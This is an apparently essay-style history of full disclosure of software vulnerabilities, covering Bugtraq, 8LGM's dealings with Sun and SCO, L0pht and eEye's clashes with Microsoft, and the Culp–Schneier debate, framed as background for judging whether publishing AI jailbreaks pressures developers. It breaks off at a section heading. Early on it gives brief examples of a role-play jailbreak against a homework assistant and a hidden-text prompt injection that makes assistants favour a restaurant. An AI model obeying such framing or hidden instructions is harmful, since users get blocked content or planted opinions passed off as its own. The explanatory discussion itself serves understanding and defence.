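# Full disclosure of software flaws, its effect on vendors, and jailbreak publication as pressure on AI developers

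## How software flaws are reported and what a vendor can do about them

Full disclosure is the practice of publishing the details of a software flaw whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Many computer security researchers adopted it after 1993, and software companies disliked it from the start. Supporters argue that companies fix flaws only when the public can see them. Critics argue that publication mostly helps people who break into computers.

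A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the system should prevent. An exploit is working code, or a set of instructions, that uses a vulnerability. The vendor is the company or project that makes the software. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Usually only the vendor can issue a patch, and users often have to install it themselves.

AI developers, the companies that train and offer AI models, now face a related problem with jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a school might run a homework assistant that should give hints but never full solutions. A pupil could ask it for a short play in which a teacher reads the whole solution aloud, and the model would write the play with the solution in it. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks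 a wide range of harmful behavior.

One defense is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The school could put one between the assistant and the pupil to block any answer that contains a full solution, whatever story the pupil used to frame the request. But a classifier strict enough to block the play may also block a worked example that the teacher wanted the class to see.

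The victim of a prompt injection is the user of an AI system. Someone hides instructions in a web page, an e-mail or a document, and the system reads them and follows them against the user's interest. For example, a restaurant owner might put white text on a white web page telling AI assistants to rank the restaurant above its rivals. A user who asks an assistant to compare five restaurants then gets the owner's opinion presented as the assistant's comparison.

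Over the two decades after 1993, Microsoft and other vendors built security response teams, began releasing patches on a schedule, and agreed on rules with the researchers who found their flaws. Did publishing flaws cause these changes, or would they have happened anyway? Can people who publish or report jailbreaks change how AI developers behave in the same way? To judge the AI case, we first need to understand how a published flaw affects an ordinary software vendor.

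### The life of a vulnerability

In February 1996 Jennifer Myers posted a warning to Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws. It concerned phf, a small program that came with two popular web servers and let visitors look up people's addresses and phone numbers. The programmers had tried to strip dangerous characters from visitors' input but had missed one, so an outsider could make the server run commands.

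*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) uses phf to illustrate the states that a vulnerability can pass through. Birth occurs when the flawed software goes into use, so flaws that exist only in development and testing do not count. Discovery occurs when someone notices that the flaw matters for security. Often nobody else ever learns the date, because that person may keep quiet. Disclosure is the step Myers took. Correction and publicity followed within weeks, as IBM, CERT/CC (the US coordinating body for such reports) and its Australian counterpart published advisories explaining the fix. Scripting came in June, when someone released a program that automated an attack. Death occurs when hardly any vulnerable machines remain, which tends to happen more because owners retire old machines and attackers lose interest than because everyone has patched.

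Reported intrusions through phf did not climb until August 1996, half a year after the disclosure and the fix, and they continued until November 1998.

Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram Newsletter*, plotted the danger from a software flaw over time and called the area under the curve the window of exposure. The danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw and rises as word spreads. It jumps by orders of magnitude once someone writes an exploit, because people with no skill can then attack, and copies of the tool cost nothing. A patch reduces the danger, though never to zero.

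Defenders are worst off before the vendor knows about a flaw, because an attacker who has found it faces no patch and no warning. Once the vendor knows, those attackers keep their advantage until a patch is out, and if someone publishes the details before then, many more attackers start using the flaw. Even after a patch is released, machines can stay vulnerable for a long time because nobody has installed it, as happened with phf. Careful organizations delay installation to test patches first, and Schneier complained that there were too many patches, many of them sloppily written.

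Arbaugh and colleagues found that tail of intrusions in all three of their case studies. Besides phf, they followed a pair of flaws in mail server software from the University of Washington and one in BIND, the program that translates internet names into numeric addresses. Each time, patches were available at least a month before sites reported intrusions. Intrusions through BIND still went on for six months, although the internet depends on it and the people who run it might be expected to patch quickly. Arbaugh and colleagues conclude that automation, more than disclosure, sets off mass break-ins, though they grant that the scripts that automate attacks can only come after some disclosure.

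The three cases are decent evidence about slow patching but poor evidence about secrecy. They had the most incidents in CERT/CC's records for 1996 to 1999, and sites reported a break-in only if they noticed it and were willing to admit it. A flaw that a few careful attackers kept to themselves would not have been included. Because the fixes came quickly, the data also cannot show what happens when a vendor delays acting on a report.

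### What the finder can do

Someone who finds a vulnerability can keep quiet, tell the vendor privately, or publish.

If the person who finds a flaw tells no one, the vendor loses nothing, but users remain exposed to the next person who finds it. Intelligence agencies have a particular reason to stay silent. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagined the head of a US agency whose staff had found a way into Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would preserve the agency's access to the computers of 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese.

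A private report gives the vendor time to write and test a patch before most attackers learn of the flaw. Most users don't know about it either, so they cannot switch the program off or work around the flaw in the meantime. They depend on the vendor to act, and Schneier's *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007) says that before full disclosure, vendors ignored private reports and some threatened the senders with legal action. When researchers announced that a flaw existed without giving details, vendors called it theoretical. Schneier campaigns for full disclosure, so his history may be one-sided, but he had noted an example of this last response when it happened in 2001. Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption system and withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law, and Intel dismissed the break as theoretical.

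How dangerous is the wait for a patch? A lot turns on whether anyone else already has the flaw. Rauch, in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999), held that whatever one person finds, someone else has probably found or will find, and reported that exploits had surfaced in a number of cases between the private report and the patch. (Rauch was a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq.)

A toy calculation of Anderson's suggests the opposite. It assumes a large product with a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in a billion hours of testing. A lone attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year should find one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours should find about 10,000 (Anderson has 100,000, apparently a slip), so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about one in a hundred. Anderson wanted to show that attack is easier than defense, but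 the calculation also implies that two finders will rarely have the same bug, and so publishing one usually does tell attackers something new. However, it assumes that everyone searches at random, while real finders share tools and look for the kinds of flaws that have recently been in the news. The true overlap is surely higher than one percent, but neither Anderson nor Rauch could say how much higher.

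Publishing a flaw lets users judge their own risk and act on it, and forces the vendor to answer to customers and the press, but it also gives attackers the details at the same time. Finders still have to decide how much to publish. Schneier wanted demonstration code included, partly because vendors deny vague claims and partly because outsiders need the code to check that a patch works. But in the same essay he called it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use attack tools, and he opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control.

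In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, then publishes it when a patch is ready or an agreed time has passed. Some finders set a fixed deadline at the outset. This used to be called responsible disclosure, and Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* dates the newer name to 2010, when Microsoft dropped the loaded word "responsible". CERT/CC today advises finders to try the vendor before going public, even with flaws that CERT/CC declines to handle. Rauch saw no conflict between telling the vendor first and full disclosure, and said that many finders already did both. Schneier, more harshly, said that private reporting works because the vendor knows publication comes next, and that it will stop working if that threat goes away.

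### Why a vendor may wait

A vendor that leaves a flaw unpatched may be acting in its own financial interest. Suppose a flaw will cost customers $10 million in break-ins and cost the vendor $100,000 in lost sales and support calls, while a patch costs $1 million to write, test and ship. Customers as a group would gladly pay for the patch, but the vendor would lose $900,000 by making it. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. Schneier argued that vulnerabilities are largely an externality to software companies, and that a smart vendor therefore treats them as a public relations problem.

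In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader named Ben Liddicott objected that harm to a paying customer is not an externality, because buyers who expect break-ins will pay less for the software and the vendor will lose money too. That is right if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, but mostly they can't. Anderson explained the result with the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. In a market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, buyers who cannot tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer, and the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, a vendor that spends heavily on security cannot charge more for it if buyers cannot see that its software is safer.

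Vendors also benefit from releasing software early. Software becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, so a vendor that enters a market quickly has a good chance of keeping it. Anderson called it perfectly rational to ship now and get the product right by version 3. Richard Pethia, the manager of CERT/CC, told a US Senate subcommittee in 1996 that vendors were concentrating on time to market and would probably continue to do so until customers demanded safer products.

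Anderson's best evidence that it matters who bears the loss comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer. American banks suffered much less fraud, and they spent less on security. Publishing a flaw may have a similar effect, even though it does not change who is liable, by turning part of the customers' loss into damage to the vendor's reputation. In the example above, if a newspaper story would cost the vendor $2 million in sales, the $1 million patch becomes worth paying for. Economists later built formal models of vendors' delay.

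In *Re: FIRST and CERT*, a message to Bugtraq, however, the Purdue University computer scientist Spafford (1994) granted that some vendors were slow but predicted that wide disclosure would lead few vendors to act faster, or at all. Neither Spafford nor Schneier gave figures.

### Closed lists and CERT

Around 1990, people rarely published software flaws. Administrators of Unix machines, which made up much of the early internet, discussed them on mailing lists that most people could not join. Burt (1987) announced the rules of one such list in *Unix Security Mailing List reborn*. Applicants needed full administrative control of a machine that belonged to a company, a government body or an educational institution, or the approval of the administrators between them and such a machine. Bulletin boards, home computers and student-run workstations did not qualify. Burt also complained that over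 the past year the list had received only requests to join and no reports of flaws.

By 1989 Neil Gorsuch was running a security mailing list known as Zardoz, after the machine that hosted it. According to *Security mailing list* (Gorsuch, 1989), its purpose was to warn administrators of serious dangers before they became common knowledge. Gorsuch claimed not to believe in security through obscurity but would not spread break-in methods to the world at large, and considered the list an excellent compromise. Members typically ran the computers of a large site or handled security for a large vendor, and everyone else was left out. Gorsuch vetted applicants alone in spare time, had 437 letters waiting, and refused to pay for long-distance calls to check anyone's identity. Duo recounts that even within the list, some members only hinted at new bugs, and others complained that hints were useless.

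The other channel was CERT, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency set up at Carnegie Mellon University in November 1988 after the Internet worm, a self-spreading program, had infected several thousand computers. People who found flaws reported them to CERT, which checked them, alerted the vendors and published once there was a fix. CERT/CC's *The CERT Coordination Center FAQ* (1995) says that CERT releases no vulnerability information until a patch or workaround is available. Pethia allowed an exception for major threats. Both statements date from after 1993, but CERT's early output is consistent with them. It responded to 132 reported incidents in 1989. It issued one advisory in 1988, seven in 1989 and twelve in 1990, and judging by their titles, at least four of the twelve dealt with break-ins, probes or rumors of attack.

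The rule had no date in it. A vendor that did nothing could wait indefinitely, and Schneier says that many vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for years. (CERT/CC (2000) eventually replaced the rule with publication 45 days after the first report, patch or no patch.)

In *Re: Pro Disclosure*, Vixie (1994) defended CERT's practice while acknowledging its faults, just after CERT had issued a notice about a hole in Vixie's own work. In Vixie's account, attackers generally find a hole first, and many of them use it before a defender notices and tells CERT. CERT tells the vendors, some of whom write a patch while others do nothing. CERT then announces that the hole exists, without details, and the remaining attackers learn to use it before the defenders have worked out what it was. Vixie wanted defenders to get the details sooner but saw no way to tell them without also telling attackers, and so thought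 CERT's practice was the least bad option.

Gream (1994) replied the same day that CERT had known for about 18 months of a program that intruders used to capture network traffic, but had warned the public only once its use was rampant. If that is accurate, the delay was worse than the kind people usually complained about, because the program was an attack tool and no vendor had to patch a product before CERT could issue a warning. Spafford had also complained about CERT, and thought its disclosure policy had largely reduced it to helping sites clean up after break-ins. But Spafford also pointed out that response teams had little money, usually had no source code to examine unless they worked for the vendor, and could be sued for bad advice. They were all arguing on Bugtraq, an open forum started in 1993.

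## Bugtraq and the Unix vendors, 1993–1996

Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq on 5 November 1993 as a mailing list that anyone could join. Chasin (1994), in *FROM THE MODERATOR*, restated its charter, which called for detailed discussion of Unix security holes, "what they are, how to exploit ...". Breaking into systems was off topic, and Chasin banned stolen passwords and credit card numbers. The charter had no rule about patches, so members could publish flaws that the vendor had not fixed, had refused to fix or had never heard of.

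Bugtraq appealed to people largely because CERT's advisories were slow and vague. Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs* that the list had no moderator at first, so a post went straight to every member. In the first archived thread, Peter Shipley wrote about a recent CERT advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked him for giving the facts "without a bunch of legal noise".

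Karl Strickland, who ran a group called 8LGM with Neil Woods, had harsher complaints. In *SCO (was Re: pt_chmod)*, Strickland (1994) said that CERT took in reports and gave nothing back. Strickland wrote that people had known of a hole in the Unix printing software since about 1986, but that CERT had found it too sensitive to handle and never issued an advisory. Strickland had also installed a fix for a login flaw in FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, and said that CERT would not share what it knew about that flaw.

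Some Bugtraq members wanted the details of flaws regardless of the effect on vendors. In *full disclosure*, der Mouse (1994) described looking after one machine that ran NetBSD, a free Unix, and another that ran an old system there was no money to upgrade. No company was going to send patches for either. "I am my own vendor", der Mouse wrote. Without the details, an administrator in that position could not tell whether a machine was vulnerable.

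### 8LGM and Sun

8LGM published its findings for free and at first included working exploits. One attacked the mail program in SunOS, Sun Microsystems' version of Unix, and gave any user full control of the machine. Sun released a patch after five weeks, which Woods later mocked because it stopped only that script. In May, 8LGM (1994) reported that the flaw was still there and that attackers were now almost certain to succeed.

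Sun needed several more attempts. A patch from September 1994 repaired the original problems, but 8LGM announced in November that another hole in the same program, which it had reported to Sun some time before, was still open. 8LGM had written its own fix but couldn't publish it because of the copyright in Sun's code, so it sent the fix to Sun. The following April, in */bin/mail vulnerabilities*, an administrator was still asking whether Sun had issued the follow-up patch and whether it worked (Arnold, 1995).

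### SCO's patches

Many readers had objected to the exploits 8LGM published, and it would now announce flaws without explaining how to exploit them. Woods (1994) explained in *In reply to comments about new policy* that 8LGM had asked the Unix community how to proceed and had followed the answer, though Woods and Strickland still believed in full disclosure.

On 28 November 1994, 8LGM applied this policy to the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO), which sold a version of Unix for PCs. In its advisory on SCO's login program, it named the program and the version, warned that any user could take full control, and told readers to get a patch from the vendor. It promised to publish exploit details once a patch was available. Similar advisories covered other SCO programs.

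SCO listed six fixes on its public server on 29 November and sent an advisory the next day. Two were for programs in which 8LGM had not announced a flaw. SCO had also opened a new area on the server for quick security fixes. Semenyuk (1994) wrote in *8lgm advisories* that the company had "reacted amazingly fast".

Then an SCO employee, Bela Lubkin, told Bugtraq what had happened inside the company. 8LGM had reported the flaws long before, leaving SCO more than enough time to deal with them. "We were slacking," Lubkin wrote. Programmers had corrected the code for future versions but had not made patches for the versions customers were running. They started on the patches in earnest only when 8LGM said it was going to post.

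Lubkin was still angry that 8LGM had refused to wait while SCO finished the patches, which therefore went out "in haste and poorly packaged". In a second post Lubkin called the refusal "infoterrorism" and said that with a short delay SCO could have supplied proper installation scripts. But Lubkin had been asking the company for security fixes for some time, and admitted that 8LGM's approach helped a lot, because management could no longer ignore the problem.

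Strickland remembered the negotiations differently. 8LGM had offered to postpone publication for another week if SCO gave a reason, and nobody had answered. SCO had at first planned to fix the flaws only in its next release. On 25 November Lubkin had written that it would be "a heroic act" for SCO's support staff to get an official update out within six weeks. The patches appeared about two days after the advisories. Strickland thought that without publication, customers would have been lucky to get them within three months.

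The six weeks and the two days are not directly comparable, because the first figure was for an official update and the second was for a set of preliminary patches. In its advisory, which CERT (1994) passed on to its own readers on 5 December, SCO warned that it had not fully tested these patches and could not officially support them.

### Klaus against Spafford

The argument on the list had begun before SCO released anything. Dave Brookshire, surprised that 8LGM was now holding back details, wrote that the best thing about full disclosure was that it got people a good patch faster. Spafford replied that there was no evidence for this. Staff at computer companies had given him the impression that publication sometimes made them release fixes with less testing, some of which did not completely solve the problem.

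In another post, Spafford supported publishing the details of a flaw once the vendor had fixed it or clearly never would, and opposed only the immediate release of exploits. He conceded that most vendors could do better, and some much better, but said too many people on the list preferred "extortion" to constructive ways of encouraging them.

When SCO's patches came out, Christopher Klaus, who ran a security consulting company, posted SCO's advisory under the title *Full Disclosure works, here's proof*. Klaus (1994) asked how long everyone would have waited if 8LGM had told only CERT and SCO. Spafford bet the patches would have taken just as long. Klaus pointed to Lubkin's admission and said Spafford did not understand how companies think. He said they first ask how many people know about a problem and use the answer to decide how urgent it is.

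Klaus had worked with enough companies to have an informed opinion, and labeled it as opinion, but as a security consultant, Klaus stood to gain when customers worried about security. To settle the matter, Klaus proposed that CERT publish a graph showing which companies had received reports, how long each had taken to fix the flaw, and whether the flaw had been public. CERT was well placed to do this because the reports went through it.

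Casper Dik questioned whether this was full disclosure, since 8LGM had announced that SCO's programs had holes but not what the holes were. He added that nobody had seen fixes like SCO's when 8LGM published complete exploits earlier. Dik thought the episode supported a delayed form of full disclosure. Klaus answered that what mattered was telling everyone instead of a few organizations, with or without an exploit, and he attributed the difference in results to the companies.

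Dik called this "time-lapsed" full disclosure, using John DiMarco's phrase. DiMarco, who managed computers at the University of Toronto, had suggested a few days earlier that finders should say nothing until a patch existed, announce the flaw and the patch together, and publish most of the remaining details some weeks later, but never a ready-made exploit. His proposal was close to coordinated disclosure, but like CERT's rule it set no deadline, so SCO could have kept 8LGM waiting.

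### How much the SCO case proves

Lubkin's post is unusually good evidence about SCO. Spafford was right that publication doesn't necessarily cause the patch that follows it, and he compared people who assume it does to pigeons that peck a key because food once happened to appear. But Lubkin did not have to guess from the order of events. Someone inside the company, who had no wish to flatter 8LGM, said when the work began and why. Spafford seems to have lost his bet in SCO's case.

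As in Schneier's account of private reports, the threat to publish got SCO to work, since the company was already rushing to finish its fixes when the advisories appeared. The threat was probably believable because 8LGM had already published exploits for Sun's mail program.

Spafford's other worry, about the quality of patches, is better supported. SCO's own description of its patches fits it, and Sun's mail patches are a worse example. Richard Huddleston offered Lubkin's post as the evidence Spafford had asked for, but granted that it also showed the threat of disclosure rushing bad patches out. Steve Bellovin of AT&T took no side on disclosure but quoted Fred Brooks, who wrote a classic book on software projects and put the chance that fixing one defect introduces another at 20 to 50 percent. Strickland answered that customers would rather have patches soon, even on punched cards. That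 is a fair answer for an incomplete patch, but not for one that makes attack easier, as Sun's had.

We can't know whether SCO would eventually have patched its existing versions if 8LGM had kept quiet, but a similar case at Sun suggests it might not have. In *SNI-18 pre-discovered in June 1994*, bukys (1997) described reporting a flaw privately to Sun and CERT in May 1994. Newer Unix releases no longer had the flaw, but SunOS 4 still did, and when someone else published it in September 1997, bukys believed that Sun had never issued a patch for that version. Likewise, SCO had a fix for future customers but none for existing ones until 8LGM set a date.

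These two anecdotes are not enough to establish a general rule, and one comes from an employee who stressed that these were not SCO's official views. Spafford described a proper test, in which researchers would choose flaws of similar type and severity, publish a random half and report the rest privately, then compare the speed and quality of the fixes. The vendors would not know about the test. No one on the list had evidence of this kind. Economists later studied patching speed statistically, using data that nobody had in 1994.

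### Why vendors paid attention

Bugtraq had about 2,000 members in October 1994 and 2,500 by May 1995. They were a tiny share of computer users, but many ran Unix machines for organizations that bought from Sun, IBM or SCO. Goerzen and Coleman found messages from NASA and university addresses in the early archive, alongside messages from independent hackers. When 8LGM named a product and a version, its readers included some of that product's customers.

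These readers complained to the vendor. Bill Nickless of Argonne National Laboratory wrote that many people there had "beat on IBM" over a login hole that had long been fixed in other Unix systems. Nickless had some sympathy for IBM because its programmers had nowhere to get a list of known holes in related systems. If that was the problem, public reports helped vendors learn from one another's mistakes, apart from any embarrassment the reports caused.

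Klaus argued that administrators could get money for security from management more easily if everyone on the internet knew about a problem, and that they might not bother to patch a hole that only SCO and CERT had heard of. Lubkin found it ridiculous to skip a patch for that reason. It may have been, but it seems plausible that busy administrators would do it, and Bellovin thought it rational not to install a patch if you did not expect the flaw to affect you.

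A vendor's behavior could also become public. In *From the moderator*, Chasin (1995) invited members to post their experiences with vendors, along with exploits and fixes. Strickland had already done so, quoting Lubkin's private message about the six weeks where SCO's customers could read it and asking SCO to send someone who could speak for the company. The posts stayed in archives that anyone could read.

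Vendors began to use the list themselves. Mark Graff of Sun posted one of the company's security bulletins there in February 1995, and in August he told members that Sun was working on a fix for a newly published flaw. CERT adjusted too, thanking Strickland and Woods by name in its January 1995 advisory on mail programs.

The pressure on vendors was limited because Bugtraq did not represent all their customers. Spafford taught tutorials for people who ran large computer centers and were just moving to Unix. He described them as unable to program in C, forbidden to use free software and often not on the internet. They depended entirely on the vendor's patches. Years later, Christey (2002) had heard several major vendors call the security community a small, if vocal, part of their customer base.

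### Moderation and the Full-Disclosure list

Chasin made Bugtraq a moderated list on 5 June 1995, complaining of a "ridiculous amount of noise". The list had stopped running by spring 1996, when Elias Levy, known as Aleph One, took over. In *BUGTRAQ IS BACK* (aleph1, 1996), he kept the charter and still welcomed exploits.

The list later moved to SecurityFocus, where Levy was chief technology officer. He told ZDNet that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one over ten years. In the same article, the security engineer Marcus Ranum complained that full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", people who attack computers with tools they could not have written.

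Other people thought Bugtraq had become too tame. In July 2002, Len Rose announced an unmoderated alternative in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (Rose, 2002). He wrote that Chasin had handed over a list devoted to publishing flaws immediately and in full, and that some members felt it had since changed for the worse. Symantec, which sold antivirus software, bought SecurityFocus and Bugtraq with it. Under Symantec, Bugtraq's charter, as quoted by a member in January 2004, still described it as a "full disclosure moderated mailing list". The list eventually became inactive, and Bugtraq (2026) announced its relaunch in August 2026 under the security researcher Jonathan Brossard.

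## Microsoft and the researchers who published its flaws, 1997–2001

Bugtraq's first arguments were mostly about Unix, but by 1997 many companies ran their networks on Microsoft's Windows NT, and researchers had begun looking for flaws in it. That March, two programmers released PWDump, a tool that copied the scrambled passwords stored on an NT machine. Lange (1997), in *'Utility tool' can crack user passwords*, quoted Mike Nash, Microsoft's marketing director for NT Server. Nash acknowledged the flaw but stressed that an attacker would first need an administrator's privileges. He also told customers not to use words like "dog" and "cat" as passwords.

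### L0pht and L0phtCrack

L0pht was a group of hackers who shared a rented space in Boston. On 11 April 1997 two of its members, known as Mudge and Weld Pond, released L0phtCrack, which turned PWDump's output back into readable passwords. Mudge and Weld (1997) wrote in *L0pht Advisory* that they had made the tool to audit their own networks and did not intend it for break-ins, though they knew people could use it that way.

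The tool worked because NT still stored passwords by an old method alongside a newer one. The old method treated capital and small letters as the same and split a 14-character password into two halves of seven, which an attacker could guess separately. Each half of a letters-only password has 26⁷ possibilities, or about 8 billion. An unsplit 14-letter password would have 26¹⁴, or about 60 billion billion. L0pht tried every combination of letters, digits and a few symbols in a little over three days on an ordinary PC. Nash's advice about passwords helped against programs that try words from a dictionary, but much less against programs that try every combination.

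In *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security* (Lange, 1997), Microsoft officials said they did not know L0phtCrack well enough to comment on it. Nash repeated that an attacker needed the administrator's password. L0pht said its next version would work without it but had not yet shown this, and Nash called the claim "unsubstantiated". But Philip Eskelin, an NT specialist at a recruiting firm, thought Microsoft was "blowing off" a serious problem, since attackers had several ways to get administrator privileges.

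In July, Microsoft sent staff to the Black Hat hacker conference in Las Vegas to meet L0pht, which presented a new L0phtCrack there that got around a fix Microsoft had posted earlier in the year. *Microsoft hops in bed with NT hackers* (Thurrott, 1997) quotes one of the Microsoft employees as saying, "The hackers do a service. We're listening and we're learning." This employee was, like Nash, a marketing director, which fits Schneier's view that vendors treated vulnerabilities as a public relations problem.

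Fisher (2018) collected L0pht members' memories of the period in *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'*. A member called Dildog found a flaw in Internet Explorer 4 that let an attacker take over the computer of anyone who clicked a link, and published it with working code. According to Weld Pond, Microsoft eventually e-mailed L0pht to propose that the group send in its findings first and publish them after Microsoft released a patch. The group thought this was reasonable.

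Weld Pond called this the first case of coordinated disclosure. That is probably too strong, because DiMarco had proposed much the same thing on Bugtraq in 1994. The L0pht members were also recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and their memories differed. One said L0pht had always made sure the vendor had a patch before publishing, which seems to conflict with what Dildog did.

Microsoft founded its Security Response Center in 1998, according to Redmond magazine's *MSRC* (2006). The magazine mentions a destructive virus spreading around that time but not L0pht, so it's unclear how much L0pht influenced the decision. By mid-1999 Microsoft had an e-mail address for security reports and was sending numbered security bulletins to anyone who subscribed.

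### eEye and the web server flaw of June 1999

On 8 June 1999 eEye Digital Security, a small security company, told Microsoft about a flaw in Internet Information Server (IIS) 4.0, Microsoft's web server program. The flaw let an outsider take control of a server, even one behind a firewall. eEye estimated in *Retina vs. IIS4, Round 2, KO* (1999) that the flaw affected about 90 percent of the Windows NT web servers on the internet.

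eEye complained in The Register's *Major MS Web Server security hole exposed, plugged* (1999) that Microsoft had stopped answering its e-mails after the fifth day. On 15 June, a week after its report, eEye published the flaw on Bugtraq and released a working attack program. It told The New York Times' *Microsoft Flaw Can Be Exploited* that it wanted to force Microsoft to act more responsibly.

Microsoft (1999) issued bulletin MS99-019 the same day. It had no patch yet, but it told customers how to switch off the vulnerable feature, which let people change their passwords over the web. Microsoft described taking over a server as more difficult than crashing it. The next day, eEye's chief executive, Firas Bushnaq, told InternetNews (*Microsoft Confirms IIS Server Security Hole*, 1999) that Microsoft was playing down the danger, because eEye and other companies had already taken over servers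 this way.

Microsoft released the patch on 17 June, nine days after eEye's report and two days after publication. Microsoft had also found the same kind of mistake in the handling of two other file types, and the patch corrected those too. The updated bulletin no longer described a takeover as more difficult.

Microsoft's patch came out two days after eEye published the flaw, but Microsoft had probably started work on it before then. eEye wrote in its advisory that Microsoft had confirmed the flaw, was releasing a patch and had just added the workaround to its public security checklist. Two days is also very little time to write and test a patch that covers three file types. Publication may have saved a few days here, whereas Strickland thought it had saved SCO's customers months. Nobody inside Microsoft gave an account like Lubkin's.

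Anyone could download eEye's ready-made attack tool before there was a patch. eEye defended the release in *Retina vs. IIS4, Round 2* (1999), saying it wanted to show how serious the flaw was, let other developers build on its work and "keep software vendors working hard". Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, objected in PC Week's *Security firm exposes Windows NT vulnerability* that responsible companies do not hand out tools for attacking innocent people. Security professionals also disagreed with one another. Craig Rowland wrote on a mailing list that he would sue eEye if someone used its code against his website. Vanja Hrustic replied, "Microsoft gave you the bomb, and eEye explained how to activate it".

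Microsoft said on 17 June that it knew of no customers harmed by the flaw. eEye could have avoided most of the risk by publishing the workaround and withholding the program for a few weeks.

### Credit and two-week fixes

Microsoft also rewarded finders who waited by thanking them by name in its bulletins, and it refused to thank those who published first. A finder called zeno posted a letter in which Microsoft explained that its acknowledgment policy ruled out any credit because zeno had gone public before the company could investigate and develop a patch.

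Crediting finders in bulletins required almost nothing of Microsoft, and finders cared about it. In January 2000 Pauli Ojanpera complained on Bugtraq that Microsoft had left him out of a bulletin. Brock Tellier agreed, and said that hackers on the list had done more for such companies' products than their well-paid engineers had. That April Microsoft's Response Center left out a finder named Adam Coyne by mistake and apologized to the whole list in *Addendum to MS00-019* (2000).

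Microsoft's response team was also open about its own errors. In *Retraction of Patch for "Malformed HTTP Request Header" Security Vulnerability* (1999), the team withdrew a patch on the day of its release because it had introduced an error in the web server's log files.

Microsoft had also become faster at fixing flaws. In the summer of 2000, Weld Pond wrote in ZDNet's *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* that Microsoft and Lotus had lately been fixing the flaws he reported in two weeks. He had also talked to researchers who never intended to publish, and said vendors gave them "a very different response". He had no doubt that some flaws would have gone unfixed for many more months if their finders had not been about to publish the details.

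This is close to the comparison Klaus had asked CERT to make in 1994, between reports that vendors expected to become public and reports they did not. But it is one person's impression, with no count of cases. L0pht was also famous by then, so vendors may have treated its reports as urgent partly because they trusted its work. Weld Pond himself thought disclosure could not make programmers stop repeating old mistakes and did little to make users install patches.

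### Culp's case against "information anarchy"

By October 2001, Microsoft's customers had been through a year of damaging worms. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Culp, who now managed the company's Security Response Center, blamed security researchers for part of the damage. He used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard to how people might use them.

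Culp's first premise was that software will always have vulnerabilities. All but the simplest programs contain bugs, so vendors can make their products safer but never perfect. It therefore matters how people handle the flaws they find.

Culp's second point was that published instructions had helped to create the worms. He named five, Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda, and said that each had used a flaw for which someone had already published detailed instructions. The worms used the same techniques as the instructions, and in some cases the same file names and code. In *Security woes* (Lemos, 2001), Culp said that both sides had argued from theory for years and that these five cases settled the question "conclusively".

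Culp's third argument was that publishing instructions does not bring the benefits its supporters claim. He said administrators don't need them, because they can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, just as they can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also said instructions don't get people to patch. Vendors had released the patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them.

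Supporters also claimed that publication puts pressure on vendors. Culp's answer to this was weak. He warned that if openness about flaws always leads to attacks, vendors "will have no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers", but he did not argue that the pressure fails to produce patches.

His proposal was fairly modest. He wanted finders to report a flaw to the vendor and work with the vendor on a patch. They should then announce which products have the flaw, how much damage it can do and how to fix it, but leave out instructions for exploiting it. He asked for self-restraint rather than new laws, and he expected this to reduce the number of worms but not eliminate them.

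The aspirin comparison holds for administrators who can rely on the vendor's patch, but not for people like der Mouse, who had to write their own fixes, or for anyone who wants to check that a patch works. Wanting to check was reasonable after Sun's repeated attempts to repair its mail program. Slow patching also weakens the case for withholding instructions, because if machines stay unpatched for a year, a skilled attacker has plenty of time to work out an exploit without them.

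### Schneier's reply

ZDNet published Schneier's reply, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), on 13 November. Schneier agreed with much of what Culp wanted. He thought that finders should give the vendor a few weeks' notice and that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was possibly criminal. He was also tired of companies that published flaws to sell their own products.

Schneier disagreed with Culp about why vendors fix flaws. Culp had compared publishing instructions to shouting "fire" in a crowded movie theater. Schneier replied that there really was a fire, since the flaw exists whether or not anyone mentions it. He also noted that Culp had not promised to fix flaws quickly if researchers reported them privately. Secrecy could work, Schneier wrote, if vendors believed that a flaw becomes a bigger problem the longer it stays open and acted on that belief, but their history showed that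 they didn't. He argued that until the law made vendors liable for bad software, full disclosure was the only way to motivate them.

Schneier suspected Microsoft's motives too. Gartner analysts were telling companies to give up IIS because it was insecure, so Microsoft stood to gain if customers heard less about its flaws.

Both men accepted private notice followed by publication, but they disagreed about demonstration code. Schneier still wanted it published, and he named Microsoft among the vendors that belittled flaws when there was no such code. He admitted that the line between a demonstration and an attack tool is blurry, and gave L0phtCrack as an example because its newest version was on sale to network administrators. By his standard, eEye's 1999 program seems to count as an attack tool because it came ready to use.

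Schneier's strongest claim was that full disclosure had turned an industry that ignored security into one that fixed flaws as fast as it could. Weld Pond's two weeks are consistent with that claim, but Schneier offered no measurements to support it, and Culp could fairly have asked for them.

### Code Red as a test

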